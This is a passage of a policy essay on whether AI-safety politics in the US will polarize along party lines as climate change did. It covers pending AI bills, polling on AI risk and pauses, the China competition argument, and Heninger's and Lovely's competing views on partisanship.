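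| Government power over releases | None | Can block dangerous models | Must approve advanced models first | Can block dangerous models |
| Limits on pace | No | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE draft is the strictest of the three bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim considers its biggest problem, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

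Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a strong AI law will still need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

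### Regulation or national security

If solution aversion works on AI as it did in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, Republicans are likely to doubt the danger of AI most when the remedy looks like climate regulation. The proposals most like it are approval before release, a pause, and limits on the pace of development, which closely resemble a cap on emissions.

But none of the main AI remedies is a tax, and none would visibly raise household bills as the BTU tax or cap and trade would have. Some also look more like national security measures. In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Liability is harder to place politically, since David Sacks prefers it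 to new regulation.

The Trump administration has already used a national security power against an AI company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked for access to top models up to 30 days before release but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

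A Republican administration took products off the market, which is more drastic than anything in the Accord. That counts against the idea that Republicans object to any government control over business. But the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so hostility to the company may be part of the explanation. Republicans in Congress also didn't have to vote on the action, and accepting a power that Trump holds is easier than passing a law that a Democratic president will inherit.

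Hashim describes the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach, yet no Republican is sponsoring it. Its sponsor, Schiff, led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial, so his name alone could put Republicans off. The sponsor's identity may matter more than the remedy, as it did in some of the climate research.

A law could also protect companies from the government. The July FRONTIER Act made its emergency orders the only way any federal agency could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, and it gave companies a right to a hearing. A Republican who disliked the June action could support the bill for that reason, though it might not have prevented that action, depending on the legal grounds the Commerce Department used.

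Voters show little sign of solution aversion yet. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15 covered both the danger and the strictest remedy. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) report the results.

| | Harris voters | Trump voters | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
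| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| Pause development to reduce the risk | 58% | 44% | 48% |
| Keep building because of the benefits | 28% | 40% | 31% |

Just before the poll, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow down together, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman, so many respondents would have known that a slowdown was one of the proposed remedies. Even so, most Trump voters thought the risk was at least moderate. The share of them who wanted a pause was four points higher than the share who wanted to keep building, though that difference could easily be chance. The poll wasn't an experiment, so it can't show whether hearing about a pause made anyone doubt the danger.

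Milder remedies are popular enough that many Republicans must support them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans were 30% of the sample, more than half of them must have supported the standards, even if everyone who didn't was a Republican.

### What the proposals are combined with

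Preemption of state laws is the addition that has mattered most in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to cosponsor an AI bill that included it, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, influenced by the announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In June they published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It was fairly clearly a bargain in which Democrats would get federal safety rules for the most advanced models and Republicans would get a three-year override of state laws.

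The draft was 269 pages long and also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected to preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

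In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It still overrode state laws such as those on safety audits and incident reports, but not those protecting children. Trahan's later revision doesn't override stronger state laws, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor, though the two are still talking. It looks as if the bill lost its main Republican backer because of this change, but Obernolte may have had other objections.

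A Republican can also support a bill because it leaves state laws alone. Celeste Maloy of Utah, where the White House had opposed a state AI safety bill, said the SAFE draft "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Other people want to combine AI with economic grievances. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that AI policy should deal with job losses, monopoly power, and damage to journalism and education. They thought candidates from either party could take up the cause. Their list doesn't include losing control of AI, so a movement built on it could win new laws on jobs and monopolies without addressing that risk.

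The table gives the likely effect of each addition on the two parties. The entries are judgments based on votes and polls, because these combinations haven't been tested in experiments the way climate packages have.

| Addition | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding state laws | Mostly repels | Attracts the White House and many in Congress, repels defenders of state power |
| Child safety | Attracts | Attracts |
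| Jobs | Attracts | Attracts worried voters, but may repel if the remedy is a large federal program |
| Corporate power | Attracts | Attracts critics of Big Tech such as Josh Hawley, repels the industry's allies |
| Climate | Attracts | Mostly repels |
| Civil rights | Attracts | Mostly repels |

The partisan effects of the first four additions are harder to predict than those of anything in the Green New Deal. People in both parties worry about AI's effect on jobs, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and conservatives criticize technology companies more often than they criticized oil companies. Civil rights are more likely to divide the parties, as they may have done over Colorado's insurance bill. The main provisions of the three December bills don't deal with climate or civil rights, so AI risk has so far not been combined with the issues most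 likely to drive Republicans away.

### Competition with China

Opponents of strict AI rules argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will catch up, much as the Senate objected that Kyoto exempted developing countries. In the Politico poll, a pause led by 17 points when the alternative was to keep building for AI's benefits. But respondents were split when slowing down meant possibly falling behind other countries, as Goddard reported. The questions differed in other ways too, but competition with China probably weakens support for a pause.

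The objection is much stronger against some remedies than others. If Sacks is right that the American lead is six to nine months, a three-month halt to development would use up a third to a half of it. A 30-day review before release would delay sales by at most a month, and the company could keep working on its next model during the review.

Rivalry with China can also be a reason for stricter rules. The July FRONTIER Act required safety plans to cover protecting models from theft, which would appeal to people worried about Chinese spies. In the first week of December, Republicans and Democrats both attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about Nvidia chips reaching China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it.

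The comparison with Kyoto fails in one important way. A country that cuts its carbon emissions alone gets only a small share of the benefit, but an American company that lost control of an AI system might harm Americans first. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to prevent such a loss of control even if China did nothing, though it would still face the danger from Chinese systems.

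An AI agreement would also need fewer countries than a climate agreement, because the most advanced AI comes from a few companies in the United States and China, while emissions come from everywhere. But each side would find it harder to check that the other was complying, because governments can count the coal and oil a country burns much more easily than they can see what researchers are doing inside a data center.

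Both parties objected to Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, while the China argument against limiting AI already appeals more to Trump's voters than to other people. If Democrats endorse a pause without China, that argument could widen the gap between the parties. A Republican president who negotiated limits with Beijing would have a better chance of persuading Trump's voters than Clinton and Gore had of persuading Republicans to accept Kyoto.

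## Whether climate's polarization was avoidable, and what advocates infer for AI

Some people who work on AI risk think climate change became partisan because its advocates made mistakes that AI advocates could avoid. Jeffrey Heninger made the fullest case for this view in a 2024 report for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI. Critics reply that climate change would probably have become partisan anyway, or that a partisan fight over AI would do less harm than Heninger fears.

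### Heninger's argument

According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the report, environmentalists and climate scientists sought allies among Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. That neglect and flawed proposals such as the BTU tax and the Kyoto Protocol gave fossil-fuel companies the chance to ally with Republicans.

The evidence for an alliance with Democrats begins with Al Gore, who studied under Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to research global warming, and led House hearings against Ronald Reagan's cuts to climate research. Later in the 1980s, environmental groups made climate change a main cause, partly because people who cared about forests, air pollution or saving energy could all support lower emissions. AI Impacts quotes Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, who wanted to "ride the global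 warming issue" and thought saving energy would be right even if the theory was wrong.

According to Karol, the League of Conservation Voters endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980 because it felt threatened by Reagan, and the Sierra Club joined it in endorsing Walter Mondale in 1984. Heninger dates this alliance with Democrats too late, saying that groups like the Sierra Club mostly stayed out of party politics until they endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore in 1992. The alliance began before most Americans had heard of global warming, and partly in response to a Republican candidate.

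There is some evidence of receptive Republicans. Most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate change between 1991 and 1996. Newt Gingrich belonged to the Sierra Club from 1984 to 1990, according to *Barbarians at the Gate*, a chapter of a book about the environment. A House speech in the Congressional Record (1996) attacked him for letting his conservation score fall from 66% to zero. (Speakers of the House seldom vote, so the zero may reflect very few votes.)

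But other Republicans were already hostile. In 1990, Reason writer Virginia Postrel described environmentalism as "a full-fledged ideology" in an article called "The Green Road to Serfdom", according to Reason (2017). In the early 1990s, Gingrich's conservative bloc took anti-environmental positions in about 80% of its votes, according to E Magazine. Meadows thought the most hostile Republicans were a minority until the party put them in charge of the natural resources committees after the 1994 election. Environmentalists could probably have found more Republican allies, but not necessarily among those about to lead the party.

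The claim that industry was still uncommitted is the weakest part of the argument. Oil and gas donors already leaned Republican in 1990, and Karol's figures show that Republicans also received 59% of coal's contributions, 75% of forestry's and 81% of livestock producers'. Industries that mainly wanted access gave slightly more to Democrats, who controlled both chambers of Congress. Banks gave Democrats 51% of their contributions, and defense contractors gave 53%. The industries that environmentalists fought had therefore begun to favor Republicans before Clinton proposed the BTU tax.

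### Objections to the causal claim

One critic reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference and recommended rejecting it. The critic found little evidence about what the environmental movement had chosen to do, unless Clinton and Gore count as part of the movement. The objection is mostly right. The endorsements of 1980 and 1984 are better evidence of the movement's choices than most of what Heninger cites, but they don't fit his dates. Environmentalists also worked with Republicans. The Environmental Defense Fund promoted the trading system that George H. W. Bush adopted for acid rain, and in the 2000s environmental groups courted John McCain and evangelical leaders. Karpf, who studies the movement's history, describes it as deeply pragmatic.

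The critic also complained that Heninger never works out what environmentalists should have done differently and what would have followed. Heninger suggests that Gore could have made *An Inconvenient Truth* with a Republican such as McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. But McCain was already sponsoring climate bills, which won only a few Republican votes, and Gingrich repudiated the advertisement he made for Gore's climate campaign. If a Republican champion could have prevented the split, that person probably needed to appear by the early 1990s, and Heninger doesn't identify anyone who was both willing and powerful enough.

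The alliance with Gore may have been a reasonable decision even though it turned out badly. Gore lost the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes in Florida. If he had won, people might now cite the alliance as a model for other movements.

The critic argues instead that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and that their conflict reached a crisis when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. This explains why there was a fight, but not why it divided the parties. Coal interests fought acid rain controls for a decade with Democrats among their main defenders. Norway produces far more oil per person than the United States, yet all but one of the parties in its parliament backed a national climate agreement in 2008. Norway is an imperfect comparison because it exports most of its oil and has more than two large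 parties, but it is evidence against the idea that an oil industry makes a party split inevitable.

Britain used to be one of Heninger's best examples of a country that avoided a partisan split over climate. Only a handful of MPs opposed its Climate Change Act in 2008. But in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Agreement between parties can evidently break down even after many years.

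The objections defeat Heninger's claim that better choices by environmentalists would have kept the issue bipartisan, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that those choices would have made the partisan gap smaller. Even if climate had divided the parties only as much as the most divisive non-environmental issue, the gap in the 2023 Pew survey that AI Impacts uses would still have been about 36 points.

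### Whether partisanship harmed the cause

Heninger also argues that becoming partisan was bad for environmentalism. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* bases this on public opinion, legislation and policy changes between presidents.

In 1990 more than 70% of people in each party wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years support fell sharply among Republicans and stayed about the same among Democrats, so it fell overall. Answers to four Gallup questions about global warming were roughly flat between 2001 and 2021. But support for government spending in general also fell in the early 1990s, and the share of adults who say warming has begun is higher now than in 1997. Partisanship doesn't seem to have made the cause much more popular, but the case that it made the cause less popular is weaker.

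Heninger counted major environmental laws by combining a 2013 list of laws that the Environmental Protection Agency administers with a Library of Congress guide, then adding the major amendments that Wikipedia lists for each law. By this count, Congress passed clearly more of them from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or since. The method favors the earlier period because Congress only had to create the Clean Air Act once, and because the count excludes energy and tax laws, including the Inflation Reduction Act.

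Congress also began passing fewer laws on every subject. It enacted more than 700 in 1987–1988 and fewer than 300 in 2011–2012, a drop of about 60%. Suppose it passed ten major environmental laws in one period and three in a later period of the same length. A 60% drop would have left four, so only one of the seven missing laws would need an explanation specific to the environment. The 60% figure is rough, because Congress now puts more into each bill. But without such a comparison, Heninger's count can't separate the effect of environmental partisanship from general gridlock.

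The record on treaties has the same problem. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. Heninger says it then refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001, but it approved one of these, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, in 1992, and Clinton never submitted another, the Kyoto Protocol, to the Senate. Senators have also become less willing to approve treaties on other subjects. In 2012 they rejected one on the rights of people with disabilities.

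Heninger's best evidence is that presidents keep reversing one another. George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto, and the United States has since joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. General gridlock can't explain this, because a new president has little reason to reverse a policy that both parties support.

Karol cites research showing that few major laws pass with only one party's votes, even now, but the largest American climate law did. Democrats might have spent less on climate if their own voters had cared less about it. However, Republicans cut much of the law within three years. Partisanship therefore seems to have limited how long climate policies lasted more than how ambitious they were. For AI, the harm from partisanship would depend partly on whether safeguards had to last for decades or only through a few especially dangerous years.

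### Heninger's advice and two alternatives

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises AI advocates above all to find allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts. Heninger also advises them to keep seeking bipartisan support after the first signs of partisanship, avoid badly designed bills and stay out of unrelated disputes. Another recommendation is to keep factual claims separate from policy demands, so that people who reject the policy have less reason to reject the facts.

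Much of this is sensible even if Heninger is wrong about the history, because most AI laws will need votes from both parties. But winning those votes requires concessions. To get Republican support for the Great American AI Act, Democrats had to agree to override state laws, which many of their colleagues opposed doing.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* takes the advice about unrelated disputes further. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning. People would wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay argues that AI safety groups should likewise take no position on other subjects, and that their best-known members should keep such opinions to themselves. It predicts that opponents will try to make AI safety partisan whatever advocates do.

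*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, draws a different lesson, which is that the climate movement talked too much about catastrophe and too little about everyday life. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about losing jobs and 27% about AI going rogue. But a campaign that also took up jobs would add a second cause, so advocates can't fully follow the advice of both essays. The campaigner also points out that AI has far fewer producers than carbon dioxide, that its promised benefits are larger, and that scientists agree less about its dangers.

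### Lovely's case for partisan pressure

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that advocates worry too much about partisan allies. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety. But he thinks that when a cause is popular and prominent enough, a politician who takes it up looks better without making the cause look worse.

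Lovely notes that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's license-plate cameras, many conservatives replied online that they disliked Sanders but agreed. Trump may be the only person who can halt the development of more advanced AI, so Lovely wants as many people with large audiences as possible to press him, and many of those people are partisan. Lovely also supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

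These examples are less helpful for AI than they look. Trump paused many of his tariffs in April 2025 after a sharp fall in bond prices, so investors may have influenced him more than Democrats did. Investors wanted him to retreat on tariffs, but many would lose money if he halted AI development. Lovely himself expects it to be "exceedingly difficult" to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

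For Lovely to be right about AI, Republican voters would have to keep supporting safeguards after Democrats became their main advocates. Republican support for the Green New Deal fell by about 21 points in four months. Voters would also have to care enough to punish a president who did nothing. Most Americans supported Kyoto in 1998, but abandoning it in 2001 did Bush little political harm. Higher prices are also easier to notice and blame on a president than a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Finally, Trump's decision alone would have to be enough, which it could be for an emergency order but not for a law that outlasts his presidency.

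Environmental policy is a fairly good test of Lovely's argument. In 1995 Republicans in Congress tried to weaken several popular environmental laws, and Democrats and environmental groups attacked them for it. By November Gingrich was telling reporters that his party had "mishandled the environment all spring and summer", according to High Country News. Meadows found that 13 of the 73 first-term House Republicans had started voting for environmental protection every time. The next year the Senate approved a new drinking water law 98 to 0.

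So partisan criticism did force a retreat, as Lovely would predict. But House Republicans' average conservation score had barely recovered by the end of the decade, and it later fell further. Pressure can stop an unpopular policy while the parties keep moving apart, so Lovely and Heninger could both be right, over different periods.

Someone who expects every prominent issue to become partisan might prefer a third strategy, which is to pass laws before most voters pay attention. This worked for the treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons that the Senate approved in 2022. It would be harder for AI, which voters already hear about often.

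### The limits of one case

Heninger warns against learning too much from a single movement. People study climate change because it became so partisan, which makes every step before the split look like a cause. If there are five possible causes, such as industry money and a famous Democratic advocate, they can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and American climate politics is only one of them. Comparing it with other issues that involve science can at least rule out some simple explanations.

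COVID-19 divided the parties within months. In March 2020 the Senate passed a relief law 96 to 0, and governors of both parties closed schools and businesses. That month, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told Pew that the virus was a major threat to the population's health. By July the shares were 85% and 46%, widening the gap from 26 points to 39. The restrictions disrupted nearly everyone's life at once, and politicians argued about them every day in an election year. Republicans became less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated, even though Trump's administration had paid to develop the vaccines. In August 2021 a crowd of his supporters booed him for recommending them.

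Genetically modified food has hardly divided the parties, although large companies sell it and many people reject the scientific consensus that it is safe to eat. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. That year Congress passed a labeling law with votes from both parties, overriding a stricter one in Vermont. Farm-state politicians in both parties defended the crops, no president made the subject a personal cause, and shoppers who disliked modified food could usually buy something else.
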